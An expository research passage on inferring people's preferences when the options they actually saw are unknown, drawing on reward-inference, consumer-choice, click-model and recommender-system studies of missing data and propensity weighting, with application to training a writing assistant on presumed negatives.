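Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person chose from. In their opening example, a shopper could buy a cheap, dull-looking pack of peanuts with extra peanuts or an expensive pack with flashy packaging. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

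Freedman and colleagues sort such mistakes into five classes, according to how the robot's assumed options relate to the person's real ones and whether the person could choose the best option in either set. They leave out cases where the person picks an option outside the robot's assumed set, since the robot could then detect its error.

| Class | Options the robot assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
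|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of the person's options, and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the person's options, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of the person's options, and others | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the person's options, and others | No | 2.059 |

The figures come from simulations in four gridworlds, each a map of 20 by 20 squares. A route starts in the top left corner, may cross lava, and ends at a goal in the bottom right corner or after 35 steps. The simulated person knows the true reward and demonstrates the best route in their own choice set. The robot then infers the reward twice, once with the person's real choice set and once with a wrong one, and plans a route each time. Regret is how much true reward the robot loses by using the wrong choice set, and it is negative when the mistake helps. Each class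 had 24 cases.

Median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often didn't change the robot's route. Class B3 has a high mean because of a few very bad cases, with regret as high as 24.7. In one B3 example, the person had two poor routes to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot knew of shorter routes with less lava and assumed the person had rejected them, so it concluded that the person liked long routes and lava, when they disliked both.

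The robot learns the opposite of the person's preference when their choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In B2 that set includes everything the person had, so if they had at least two options, it contains one worse than their choice. The peanut shopper falls into B2 but had noticed only one pack, so this protection doesn't apply.

Average regret is near zero in A1 and A2 because of a symmetry. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely in either order. Swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain, so losses and gains cancel over all pairs, though any single pair can still do harm. The robot also tends to be overconfident in its conclusions in A1 and underconfident in A2.

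Random choice sets are not very realistic, so a fifth gridworld used a bias that a real person might have. The person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the route and considered only routes that finished there. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava altogether without reaching the goal. The person's best available demonstration was long and crossed lava. This single small error about the person's options led the robot to infer a very inaccurate reward from the demonstration, with a regret of 0.666.

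A developer who pairs the user's email with a stranger's assumes that the user chose between those two texts. The user actually chose between that email and whatever other versions came to mind. If the user's own email is the best of them all, the mistake falls under A3 and is probably fairly harmless. But if the user would have preferred the stranger's email and never thought of writing it, the mistake falls under B3, and training on that pair teaches the model the reverse of what the user wants. This happens with the person who writes wandering emails but would like short ones.

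### Separating not noticing from not wanting

Economists use the term "consideration set" for the options a buyer actually weighs, and they usually can't observe it. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) tested how much this matters with 149 Yale students and ten products from the university bookstore. Each student had $25 and made 50 choices, each from a random subset of the products at random prices. The experimenters then carried out one of the choices. They knew which products had been on the screen, and they had made expensive products more likely to appear.

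A standard model estimated the effect of price at −0.054 when it assumed that all ten products were always available, and at −0.173 when it used the real choice sets. Students often bought expensive products because those products were on the screen more often, but under the first assumption, these purchases looked like evidence that students didn't much mind paying.

The model that ignored availability also treated rarely shown products as disliked, which is the false negative problem in a setting where the truth is known. At equal prices, students preferred one of these products to the baseline product by about 1.4 to 1 when both were on the screen, but the model estimated that they preferred the baseline by about 4 to 1.

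Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's remedy is to look for a lack of symmetry in how people respond to prices. In standard models where everyone considers everything, a dollar on the price of A raises sales of B by as much as a dollar on the price of B raises sales of A. Suppose instead that customers stay with a default, such as last year's insurance plan, until it gets bad enough to wake them up. They will then react to a price rise in their own plan and overlook a price cut in a rival one. If $\mu$ is the chance that a customer wakes up and considers every plan, the gap between the two responses gives the change in attention:

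$$\frac{\partial \log \mu}{\partial p_0} = \frac{1}{s_j}\left(\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ and $s_0$ are the default's price and market share, and $p_j$ and $s_j$ are a rival's. In the bookstore experiment, where each product had its own chance of appearing, a related model gave a price effect of −0.157 or −0.196, depending on the estimation method. Neither estimate used data on which products had been on the screen.

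The method assumes that people value a dollar equally whichever product they buy, and that the unobserved causes of attention are unrelated to the unobserved causes of liking. To find the level of attention and not just how it changes, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also assume that everyone will consider the alternatives if the default becomes expensive enough.

Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, show that without the first of these assumptions, asymmetric price responses don't prove that people overlooked a product. In one of their examples, one price response can be twice the other even though everyone considers all three products, because money left over is worth more to people who buy the first product. Symmetric responses don't prove full attention either, since people may ignore the same products whatever the prices are.

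They also prove, more generally, that if people's consideration sets stay fixed as prices change, a model in which people overlook some products can be rewritten as one in which they consider everything and find those products very unattractive. The two models predict the same choices at every price. Bhattacharya and Martin show that an economist can work out how a price change affects people's welfare without knowing which model is right. A personal assistant can't avoid the question so easily, because it shows people new options, and a user may be delighted by something they had overlooked but not by something they dislike.

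### Which options is it safe to assume?

Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, explain that in a standard choice model it can be safe to assume too few options, but not too many. To see why, suppose the target user in the running example sees joking answers only half the time. When there are no joking answers, the user picks plain and rambling ones in the usual six-to-one ratio. Overall, the user picks plain answers 73% of the time, joking ones 15% and rambling ones 12%.

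An analyst who assumes that plain, joking and rambling answers were always all available would conclude that the user prefers plain answers to joking ones by nearly five to one, when the true ratio is two to one. If the analyst compares only plain and rambling answers, the result is the correct ratio, six to one.

Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each making ten choices from up to five options, to measure the error in a model that assumes everyone always had all five. The options had one measured feature, and people's true sensitivity to it was 2.

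| Real choice sets | Average error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| 10% of people lack one random option | −0.22 |
| 50% lack one random option | −0.72 |
| 30% have only two options | −1.14 |
| 10% lack their favourite, which is slightly better than the next best | −0.35 |
| 10% lack their favourite, which is much better than the next best | −0.74 |

The error grows when the person would have liked the options that the model wrongly adds. Similarly, wrongly presuming that an item is a negative should cause the most error when the person would have liked that item best.

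One way to avoid adding too many options to the choice set is to build it from what people are known to have chosen. If someone has bought four kinds of chocolate bar over the past year, they plausibly still consider those four. When a group of people face the same options, other people's choices can also help show what a person could have chosen, but they do not show that the person rejected it.

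In a *Correction* to their survey (2022), Crawford and colleagues tightened the rules for building these choice sets because the original rules did not guarantee consistent estimates. Their findings on real chocolate purchases hardly changed. They estimated an average price effect of −1.74 when they assumed that people considered the whole range, and −0.60 when they built the sets from each person's purchases in the previous 12 months. The true figure is unknown, but the estimate clearly depends on the assumption about choice sets.

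These methods work only if the set of options each person chooses from is independent of their unobserved liking for particular options. A recommender that shows people what it expects them to like may well break this condition.

Freedman and colleagues' advice seems to go the other way. They suggest that robots should err towards a large choice set, which is more likely to include every option the person really had and so makes B3 less likely. But their figures also show that extra options are harmless on average only when the person had access to the best option. A careful developer would therefore include options that the user plausibly considered and leave out those the user never saw, such as strangers' texts.

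### Search results that people skipped

A page of search results comes much closer to meeting the five conditions. *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) used eye tracking to find out whether clicks reflect real comparisons, and *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007) gave a fuller account. Cornell students used Google for ten tasks, such as finding a particular homepage or the tallest mountain in New York. The first phase produced usable eye-tracking data for 29 students. In a second phase, with 16 more, some students unknowingly received results with the top two swapped or the whole page in reverse order.

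The students generally read from the top down. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time, the first 74%, and the fifth only 22%. So a person who clicks on a result probably saw the ones above it and passed them over, but may never have looked at the ones further down.

This suggests a rule that Joachims and colleagues call "Click > Skip Above". If someone clicks on results 1, 3 and 5, we infer that result 3 is better than result 2, and that result 5 is better than results 2 and 4. We infer nothing about results 6 and 7.

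To test the rule, five other people ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked for answering the question. The rule agreed with these judges 80.8% of the time in the first phase, whereas guessing would agree 50% of the time. The judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time, so the clicks were nearly as informative as a second person's ranking. When the results were shown in reverse order, the rule still agreed with the judges 83.0% of the time.

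A click alone is a much less reliable sign of quality. Students clicked on the top result far more than on the second, although they looked at the two about equally often. When the top two results were swapped, the judges preferred the one now in second place in 36 cases. Students clicked only on the first result in ten of these cases and only on the second in seven. Students also clicked on less relevant results when the whole page was worse. "Click > Skip Above" addresses both problems because it compares results on the same page and uses only cases where the person skipped a higher-ranked result and clicked on a lower one.

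Accuracy fell when the options were no longer side by side. Joachims and colleagues compared a clicked result with results that the student had skipped on an earlier page, before rewording the search. Agreement was 70% overall but only 55% when the results were reversed, which was statistically no better than guessing. They suspect that people compare less accurately from memory. If so, that is another reason to be cautious about pairs of texts that a user has never seen together.

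These rates are about relevance to a question, which an outsider can judge quite well. Taste in prose or music is more personal, and the study doesn't show that skips would reveal it as accurately.

### Offers, skips and complaints

Newer systems can record what they showed as well as what people chose. In *Evidence Before Sampling*, Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) worked with 10,000 customer-support conversations and nine products at the software company Intuit. They counted a negative outcome if an agent offered a product and the customer didn't buy it within 30 days. If nobody had offered the product, they treated the customer's response as unknown.

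They then used the known outcomes to make careful guesses about the unknown ones. A rule might pick out customers with a low account balance and few direct deposits. They kept a rule only if it covered enough observed customers, those customers had a reliably lower purchase rate, it added information that simpler rules lacked, and its effect was specific to the product. The last test removes customers who rarely buy anything, since not buying one product is no sign of what they think of it.

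On offers held back for testing, 94.9% of the negatives chosen this way were correct. Most of these would have been easy to get right if non-purchases were common, so the 7.5% relative improvement over the comparison methods is more informative. The test covered only customers who received an offer, and they may differ from other customers. A customer can also like a product without buying it within a month.

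Feeds and video services collect weaker signals in larger numbers. *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) separates explicit negatives, such as a thumbs-down, from implicit ones, such as a skipped video or a post scrolled past quickly. In both cases the system at least showed the person the item, though someone scrolling quickly may have considered very little of it.

An explicit dislike leaves little doubt that the person rejected an item, but the reason may still be unclear. *CoNRec* (2026) gives the example of a user who dislikes bulky footwear and wired audio equipment. A rule that responds by hiding all footwear and audio equipment will also hide things the user would have liked. Many systems also remove disliked items permanently, which leaves no way to detect whether the person has changed their mind. The paper argues that reversing a model of what people like does not predict well what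 they dislike, because the lack of a positive response usually means indifference.

Written complaints can show why someone didn't choose something. *Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* proposes linking users to the features they object to, such as jump scares in films, and using language models to separate firm limits from mild preferences.

For a writing assistant, the closest equivalent of a skipped search result is a draft that the user changes. Jeon and colleagues discuss a similar case in robotics, in which a person improves a robot's path and the choice set contains only the original path and the improved one. A user who rewrites a draft has read it, could have sent it unchanged, and has replaced it with another answer to the same task. The edit is still ambiguous if they were only correcting a date.

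## Do people dislike what is missing from their records?

A user who edits a draft reveals both what they rejected and what they wanted instead. But most records contain only what people chose. A film service may know how a member rated 200 films, and it has to decide how to interpret the tens of thousands the member never rated.

People avoid what they expect to dislike, so an item missing from someone's records is some evidence that they dislike it. But people also miss things because nobody showed them, and then the absence is only weak evidence of their taste. Recommender researchers have evidence of both causes.

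### Three ways for a rating to be missing

Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, apply the statisticians Little and Rubin's classification of missing data to ratings. Let $X$ be the ratings that everyone would give to everything, and let $R$ record which of those ratings the service has.

- Ratings are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with any rating, so that $P(R \mid X) = P(R)$. For example, a radio station draws ten songs by lottery for each listener and collects ratings of those ten only.
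- Ratings are missing at random if the gaps depend only on ratings that the service has, so that $P(R \mid X) = P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}})$. For example, the station asks about a band's second song only if the listener gave the first one five stars.
- Ratings are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing rating itself. For example, a listener doesn't bother to rate songs that bore them.

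In the first two cases, a system can fit its model to the ratings it has and ignore the gaps, but in the third, ignoring them gives wrong answers. Suppose a listener would give five stars to five songs and one star to another five, for a true average of 3. If they rate four of the songs they love and one they hate, the recorded average is 4.2. Collecting more ratings in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

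### Songs people picked and songs they were given

The classic evidence comes from LaunchCast, an internet radio service run by Yahoo!. For *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) asked each listener in August and September 2006 to rate ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000. Listeners could play a thirty-second clip of each song first. The researchers also had the ratings that the same people had given during normal use. In total, 35,786 people took part, and the main comparison covers the 5,400 who had at least ten earlier ratings.

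Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs that listeners had chosen to rate, and most of the random songs got three stars or fewer. In about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song both times, and those pairs of ratings agreed well, so listeners hadn't simply become harsher for the survey.

The survey also asked people how often they rate a song they hear, depending on what they think of it.

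| Opinion of the song | Rate such songs "very often" | Rate them infrequently or never |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 78% | 10% |
| Don't like | 64% | 13% |
| Neutral | 37% | 37% |
| Like | 73% | 2% |
| Love | 94% | 1% |

If these self-reports are accurate, someone who heard a song and didn't rate it was more likely indifferent to it than annoyed by it. This fits the point in *CoNRec* that a lack of positive response usually means indifference.

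The table also shows that 90% of people said they often or very often rate songs they hate, so a reluctance to rate such songs probably doesn't explain the shortage of low ratings in normal use. More likely, they seldom heard songs they hated. LaunchCast let listeners steer their stations towards music they liked, which Marlin and colleagues say makes the gap unsurprising. Listeners might well have liked the missing songs less than the recorded ones, although they had never rejected most of the missing songs.

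The difference between the two sets alone doesn't prove that the ratings were missing not at random. Marlin and colleagues acknowledge that a richer model might explain which ratings are missing from the ratings the service did have. They rely on both the difference and the survey, in which 65% of people said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it.

Marlin and Zemel then tested whether modeling the gaps improves predictions. One of their models gives each star level its own chance of appearing in the records, and another also lets that chance vary from song to song, since a service may promote some songs more than others. Both predicted ratings of the random songs better than three methods that ignored the gaps. But on songs that listeners had picked for themselves, a simple clustering model that ignored the gaps predicted best. A developer testing only on ordinary records would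 have chosen the wrong model for recommending new songs.

### Missing ratings as weak negatives

Steck's *Training and Testing of Recommender Systems on Data Missing not at Random* (2010) makes the case that missing ratings are useful for choosing a short list of recommendations. A patent application for the method, Steck (2012), *Recommender System with Training Function Based on Non-Random Missing Data*, gives the details. The simplest way to use the gaps is to fill each of them with the same low rating $r_0$, and to give these invented ratings a small weight $w$. Leaving out a term that keeps the model's parameters small, training minimizes

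$$\sum_{\text{recorded}} (r_{ui} - s_{ui})^2 \;+\; w \sum_{\text{missing}} (r_0 - s_{ui})^2$$

Here $r_{ui}$ is user $u$'s rating of item $i$ and $s_{ui}$ is the model's prediction. Setting $w$ to zero gives the usual method, which ignores missing ratings.

Steck measured the hit rate, which is the share of a user's five-star items that the system places near the top of its list. Steck's method had hit rates about 40–50% higher than methods that ignored missing ratings. But the test used five-star ratings that people had chosen to record, so it gives a fair estimate for the whole catalogue only if favourites are missing at random and other items are more likely to be missing than favourites are.

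In *A Generalized Probabilistic Framework and its Variants for Training Top-k Recommender Systems*, Steck and Xin (2010) checked how much depends on the assumption about favourites. They used the Netflix Prize data, in which nearly half a million people had rated about 1% of the possible pairs of person and film. They filled the gaps with two stars and gave these invented ratings weights of 0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005. There are about a hundred gaps for every real rating, so at the largest weight the invented ratings together count for about half as much as the real ones.

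They then recalculated the results assuming that people are more likely to record a favourite if it is popular. A small positive weight still beat ignoring the gaps, even when they pushed this assumption to an unrealistic extreme, but the advantage and the best weight both shrank as the effect of popularity grew. A plain bestseller list did surprisingly well if favourites were missing at random and poorly if popularity strongly affected which ones were recorded.

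None of this requires people to have rejected the missing films. Steck estimates that the items a user would rate most highly are typically a few percent of the catalogue, so a low guess is right for most missing items, whether or not the user has come across them. But it is wrong for many others. Someone who would love 3% of the 17,770 films in the Netflix data would love more than 500, and most of those will be missing from their record. The small weight lets a few real ratings of similar films outweigh the low guess.

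### Showing people what they would have missed

Finding out how people feel about items missing from their records requires showing them those items. Several public datasets were collected this way, though their methods are quite different.

| Data | People | Options | What people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 290 | 300 coats | 16 random coats each, plus 24 that they picked |
| Yahoo! | 5,400 | 1,000 songs | 10 random songs each |
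| KuaiRand | 27,285 | 7,583 videos | Random videos in their normal feed, 1.19 million times in all |
| KuaiRec | 1,411 | 3,327 videos | Nearly every video |

The last two use data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the app occasionally replaced one recommended video with a random one over two weeks. Users didn't know about the change, so their reactions are closer to everyday behaviour than survey answers would be. The app recorded twelve kinds of reaction, including clicks, likes and viewing time. The Coat and Yahoo! participants gave explicit ratings, which are easier to interpret, but those datasets are much smaller.

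Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, went further and filled in almost the whole table. They started with people who had already watched many of the same videos, then spent 15 days inserting the remaining videos into those people's feeds. The final table covers 99.6% of all user-video combinations, and the rest are missing because some users had blocked certain authors. This method biases the table towards popular videos, because the researchers selected videos that many of these users had already watched.

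With complete data, researchers can hide part of the table and see how the results change. The KuaiRec team did this to test systems that ask users questions before recommending something. The ranking of the systems changed with how much of the table was visible, even when the visible part was a random sample. It also changed when the visible part favoured popular videos or videos that people had liked. Filling the gaps with estimates helped only in some cases.

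The share of missing items that are false negatives also depends on what counts as liking something. Few people press Kuaishou's "like" button, so the KuaiRec team counted a video as a positive only if someone had watched it for more than twice its length. A video that someone watched once all the way through is therefore a negative. Under a looser rule, the same data would contain more false negatives.

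### Films missing from the records of film enthusiasts

In a newer study, *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, Smucker and Chamani (2025) asked people directly. They recruited users of MovieLens, a site where people rate films and get recommendations. For each person, they ran 22 recommendation algorithms, pooled the results, and removed every film the person had already rated. The 51 participants who completed the study judged 31,236 of these recommendations, about 600 each. They saw each film's poster, plot summary and cast, then said whether they knew the film, how much they wanted to watch it, and how they had rated it or expected to rate it.

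Of the 51 participants, 43 found at least one film that they had never heard of and expected to give four stars or more. A system that treated missing films as dislikes would therefore have had false negatives for at least 84% of these people. The participants had rated 1,425 films on average, so their records were far more complete than most.

The algorithms had chosen films they predicted the person would like, so the estimate doesn't apply to a random missing film. Participants also had to predict their ratings of films they hadn't seen, which several found hard. But other people's choices from a catalogue aren't random either, so the result is a useful warning for methods that take their negatives from similar users.

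Participants had already seen some of the missing films but never rated them, so a film can be missing from a person's record even if they watched and loved it.

The study also shows how missing items distort the usual tests of recommenders. Such a test hides some of a person's ratings and checks whether the system recommends the hidden items. If the system recommends an excellent film that the person has never rated, the test counts this as a miss. An algorithm that recommends the films with the most ratings ranked 11th out of 22 on this test, but 19th when the same 51 people judged the recommendations themselves. Popular films do well in the test partly because people are more likely to have rated them.

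Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, made this comparison on a larger scale. They ranked about a hundred versions of standard recommenders, once by the usual test and once by the fuller data from Smucker and Chamani's study or from KuaiRec. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one ranking reverses the other.

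On MovieLens, the best version of the usual test reached a $\tau$ of 0.29 for predicting which models would put films that people very much wanted to see in a top ten, so the two rankings of models agreed on about 65% of pairs. On KuaiRec, $\tau$ was negative for every version of the test, from −0.17 to −0.59, so a developer would have done better by reversing the test's ranking. The model that did best on the fuller data never ranked higher in the usual test than 23rd on MovieLens or 27th on KuaiRec.

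False negatives may not be the whole reason. Parajuli and colleagues note that they treated KuaiRec viewing times as ratings, which may have hurt some models in the usual test, and that they couldn't split the data by date. The MovieLens results may also look better than they should, because both the usual test and the fuller data favour popular films. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that a method handles missing items well when the only evidence is a test that counts missing items as misses.

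### How standard methods encode absence

Two methods from 2008 and 2009 are still common starting points for learning from implicit feedback, and they make different assumptions about missing items.

Weighted matrix factorization, which Hu, Koren and Volinsky introduced in 2008, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. The score $s_{ui}$ is the dot product of the two lists. Training pushes the score towards 1 for items in the user's record and towards 0 for all others. As Steck and Xin restate it, and again leaving out the term that keeps the numbers small, training minimizes

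$$\sum_{\text{recorded}} (1 + \alpha\, n_{ui})(1 - s_{ui})^2 \;+\; \sum_{\text{missing}} (0 - s_{ui})^2$$

Here $n_{ui}$ is how much the person used the item, for example how long they watched a show, and $\alpha$ sets how much that use affects the item's weight. Every missing item counts as a weak dislike because recorded items have larger weights.

He, Tang and colleagues (2018) observe in *Fast Matrix Factorization with Non-Uniform Weights on Missing Data* that methods like this typically give all missing entries the same weight to save computation. But not watching a widely advertised film is stronger evidence of dislike than not watching one that played in a single cinema.

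In *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2020) assume that a person clicks on an item exactly when they see it and it is relevant to them, so the chance of a click is the chance of exposure times the chance of relevance. They prove that, under this assumption, the loss of weighted matrix factorization is biased unless everyone sees everything.

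An invented example shows how serious the bias can be. Suppose that people in some group would like film A 80% of the time but have only a 5% chance of being offered it. They would like film B 10% of the time but have a 90% chance of being offered it. A then appears in 4% of their records and B in 9%. If recorded items have ten times the weight of missing ones, and the model can give each film any score, the best score is 0.29 for A and 0.50 for B. The system therefore recommends B, which people are far less likely to enjoy, and it would do so whatever weight recorded items had.

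Bayesian personalized ranking, or BPR, which Rendle and colleagues introduced in 2009, doesn't label missing items as bad. It assumes only that the user prefers each item in their record to each item outside it. For a recorded item $i$ and a missing item $j$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(s_{ui} - s_{uj})$$

with another term that keeps the model's parameters small. This has the same form as the DPO loss, with item scores in place of implicit rewards. BPR makes no assumption about how two missing items compare, or two recorded ones.

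The assumption is weaker than giving missing items a score of zero, but it is still wrong whenever the user would have preferred the missing item. In the example, if the two films enter records independently, a record that has B but not A is about 2.4 times as common as one that has A but not B. BPR would learn that this group prefers B to A by 2.4 to 1. The next section covers methods meant to correct this by estimating exposure.

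Both methods train every missing item to score below the recorded ones, so a model that fit this training perfectly would have nothing to recommend. They work because the model has too few numbers to memorize everyone's record. If people who liked the same films as the user also liked film A, the shared numbers raise A's score even though A is one of the user's negatives, so the model can still recommend a film that was wrongly treated as disliked.

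### From missing items to other people's texts

Someone may have come across a catalogue item that is missing from their record, by seeing the poster, reading a review or scrolling past the thumbnail. They have almost certainly never seen another person's email, and the earlier calculation showed that absence is no evidence of dislike when the person was never exposed to the item.

The other reason weak negatives work in recommenders is that most of a catalogue doesn't suit any given person. That may not be true of texts either. The random songs in the Yahoo! study came from a catalogue full of music the listener had no interest in. Other people's reviews and emails are mostly competent answers to ordinary tasks, and the target user might be happy with many of them. They may be more like the films the algorithms picked for Smucker and Chamani's participants than a random selection.

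The two methods also weight negative evidence differently. Steck and Xin spread it over the entire catalogue and counted each missing film at most 1/200 as much as a real rating, so one false negative hardly matters. Ma and colleagues normally use as many thumbs-down texts as thumbs-up texts, so each presumed negative has far more influence on the model.

A developer could directly estimate what share of presumed negatives are false by copying the Yahoo! design. They would show each user ten random texts that other people wrote for tasks the user also faces, and ask which ones the user would have been content to send. The estimate would be the share of acceptable texts, averaged over enough users.

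## Can records be corrected for what people never saw?

Asking people about things they didn't choose takes up their time, so researchers have mostly tried to correct the records they already have. They usually start from the assumption, which Saito and colleagues make, that a person clicks on an item exactly when they see it and like it. If $\theta$ is the chance that they see it, $\gamma$ is the chance that they like it, and the two are independent, then

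$$P(\text{click}) = \theta \times \gamma$$

Dividing by exposure corrects the records, but only if the exposure is known. In the earlier example, film A has 5% exposure and appears in 4% of records, while film B has 90% exposure and appears in 9%. Dividing gives the true shares of people who would like each film, 80% and 10%, which puts the two films in the right order.

### One click rate, many explanations

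Suppose 10% of people click on an item. Perhaps 10% saw it and all of them liked it, or everyone saw it and 10% liked it. A 25% chance of seeing it and a 40% chance of liking it would fit just as well. A million more records would make the 10% figure more precise but wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations. Statisticians call it an identification problem when different explanations predict exactly the same data. Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* that recommender records have this problem in general.

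Search engines face a version of this problem with position. If result A always appears first and result B always second, A's extra clicks may come from its relevance or from its place on the page. Many ranking models add a score for position to a score for relevance. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that when the order never changes, one score can be raised and the other lowered by the same amount without changing any predicted click. The search engine can separate the two effects by sometimes showing B first. If B then gets as many clicks as A did in that position, position explains the difference.

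It is enough for one result to appear in both first and second place, another in both second and third, and so on down the page, without every result swapping places with every other. Hager and colleagues prove that similar results in different places can approximately substitute for the same result appearing in both, provided relevance changes smoothly with the features the model uses.

Even with such data, *Identifiability Matters* (2023) finds that clicks reveal relevance only up to a scale factor. The unknown scale doesn't affect ranking, because doubling every score leaves the order unchanged. It does matter for judging presumed negatives, because a 40% chance that the user likes an item and an 80% chance give different estimates of how often the method is wrong.

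A service can get the extra information in three ways. It can show some items at random, so that it knows each item's chance of appearing. It can keep impression logs, which record what was on the screen. Or it can make an assumption about exposure, usually that people see popular items more often.

Impression logs are the cheapest good option for a company, but Xu and colleagues note that public datasets rarely include them. The logs also don't record whether a person looked at what was on the screen. Ren, Tang and Zhu (2022) explain in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Biased Continuous Feedback* that the stage of a recommender that picks candidate items often treats everything a user hasn't chosen as a possible negative, while the later ranking stage uses items the system showed and the user passed over.

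### Weighting the records that exist

The chance that an entry makes it into the record is its propensity. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) bring a standard tool from medical statistics to recommenders, inverse propensity weighting, which counts each recorded rating $1/P$ times if its propensity is $P$. To estimate a model's average error over $n$ pairs of user and item, one adds up the weighted errors on the recorded pairs and divides by $n$:

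$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{recorded}} \frac{\text{error}_{ui}}{P_{ui}}$$

The same calculation works for an average rating. The listener from earlier would give five stars to five songs and one star to five others, but rates only four of the songs they love and one they hate. If loved songs have an 80% chance of getting a rating and hated songs 20%, each recorded five-star rating counts 1.25 times and the one-star rating counts five times. The total is 4 × 5 × 1.25 + 1 × 5, or 30. Dividing by ten songs gives the true average of 3, while the unweighted average of the recorded ratings is 4.2.

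The estimate is right only on average. If the listener happens to rate two hated songs, it rises to 3.5, and if they rate none, it falls to 2.5. Every propensity must also be above zero, because no weight can correct for a type of song that never gets a rating.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the estimate on film ratings that they had filled in completely, so they knew the true errors. They then revealed 5% of the ratings, with high ratings more likely to appear. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films and had a true average error of 0.102. Another gave five stars to four-star films and had an error of 0.026. The unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. Weighting by the known propensities gave 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

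On a real service, users decide what to rate and nobody knows the propensities. The paper estimates them in two ways. The first compares the records with a small random sample. If five-star ratings are 25% of the records but 5% of the random sample, a five-star rating is five times as likely as the average rating to be recorded. This method assumes that only the rating itself affects whether it is recorded. The second method needs no random sample. It uses known features, such as a shopper's age or whether a shop promoted a coat, to predict which ratings appear in the records.

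Both approaches predicted ratings of randomly chosen items better than making no correction. On the Yahoo! songs, where 5% of the random ratings were used to estimate the propensities, weighting cut the average error from 1.15 stars to 0.81. On coats, where the propensities came from features alone, it cut the error from 0.92 to 0.86. The larger gain on the songs fits the idea that a little random exposure helps a lot, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

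The propensity estimates don't have to be perfect. If an estimate is twice the true value, the affected ratings count half as much as they should. In Schnabel and colleagues' simulations, weighting with poor estimates never did worse than no weighting.

### Guessing why something is missing

Ratings are easier to correct than clicks. A recorded one-star rating shows that the person saw the item and disliked it, and it can stand in for missing one-star ratings. A click record has no dislikes, so correcting it requires working out which unclicked items the person saw.

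Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, treat exposure as a hidden variable and estimate it together with liking. Their method, exposure matrix factorization or ExpoMF, goes back and forth between two steps. Given its current estimate of a user's tastes, it works out how likely the user is to have seen each item they didn't click. It then re-estimates the tastes, giving each missing item a weight equal to that chance. If clicks follow the simple product, Bayes' rule gives

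$$P(\text{seen} \mid \text{no click}) = \frac{\theta(1-\gamma)}{1-\theta\gamma}$$

With the true values, someone who didn't click on film A has a 1% chance of having seen it, compared with 89% for film B. Among 100 people, film A has 4 clicks, and its 96 missing clicks count as 1 person who saw the film without clicking. The estimated rate of liking is therefore 4 in 5, or 80%. ExpoMF uses a bell curve instead of this formula, but it also gives less weight to a missing click on an item the user would probably have liked.

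For example, one listener in their data played mostly indie rock. The listener's training record lacked two very popular songs, one by the indie band Florence and the Machine and one by the pop singer Katy Perry. The model estimated that the listener probably hadn't come across the first song and probably didn't like the second. The listener had played the first, but the researchers had hidden that record for testing. The model was wrong about exposure but right not to treat the missing play as a dislike.

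Clicks on a single song aren't enough to separate exposure from liking. To separate them, ExpoMF relies on the tastes that listeners share and on an exposure level for each item, which ends up closely following popularity. Performance was very sensitive to the exposure level when Liang and colleagues set it by hand, so they had the model learn it.

The gains over weighted matrix factorization were small. The share of hidden clicks that appeared in the top 20 rose from 12.8% to 13.9% for bookmarked research papers and from 19.5% to 20.1% for songs, but fell from 12.2% to 11.8% for places people visited. These figures are adjusted for users with more than 20 hidden clicks. Hidden clicks also depend on exposure, so these tests are weak evidence about what people like.

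Saito and colleagues object that ExpoMF learns mostly from popular items. In the film example, 100 people count as 5 observations of film A and 90 of film B. This imbalance does no harm if the model can give each film any score, but a real model has too few numbers to fit everything well, so it will become less accurate on film A in order to become more accurate on film B.

### An unbiased estimate from clicks

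Saito and colleagues' own estimator lets every pair of user and item count equally. Let $Y$ be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, let $\delta^{(1)}$ be the model's loss if the user likes the item, and let $\delta^{(0)}$ be its loss if they don't. The estimator averages the following over all pairs:

$$\frac{Y}{\theta}\,\delta^{(1)} + \left(1 - \frac{Y}{\theta}\right)\delta^{(0)}$$

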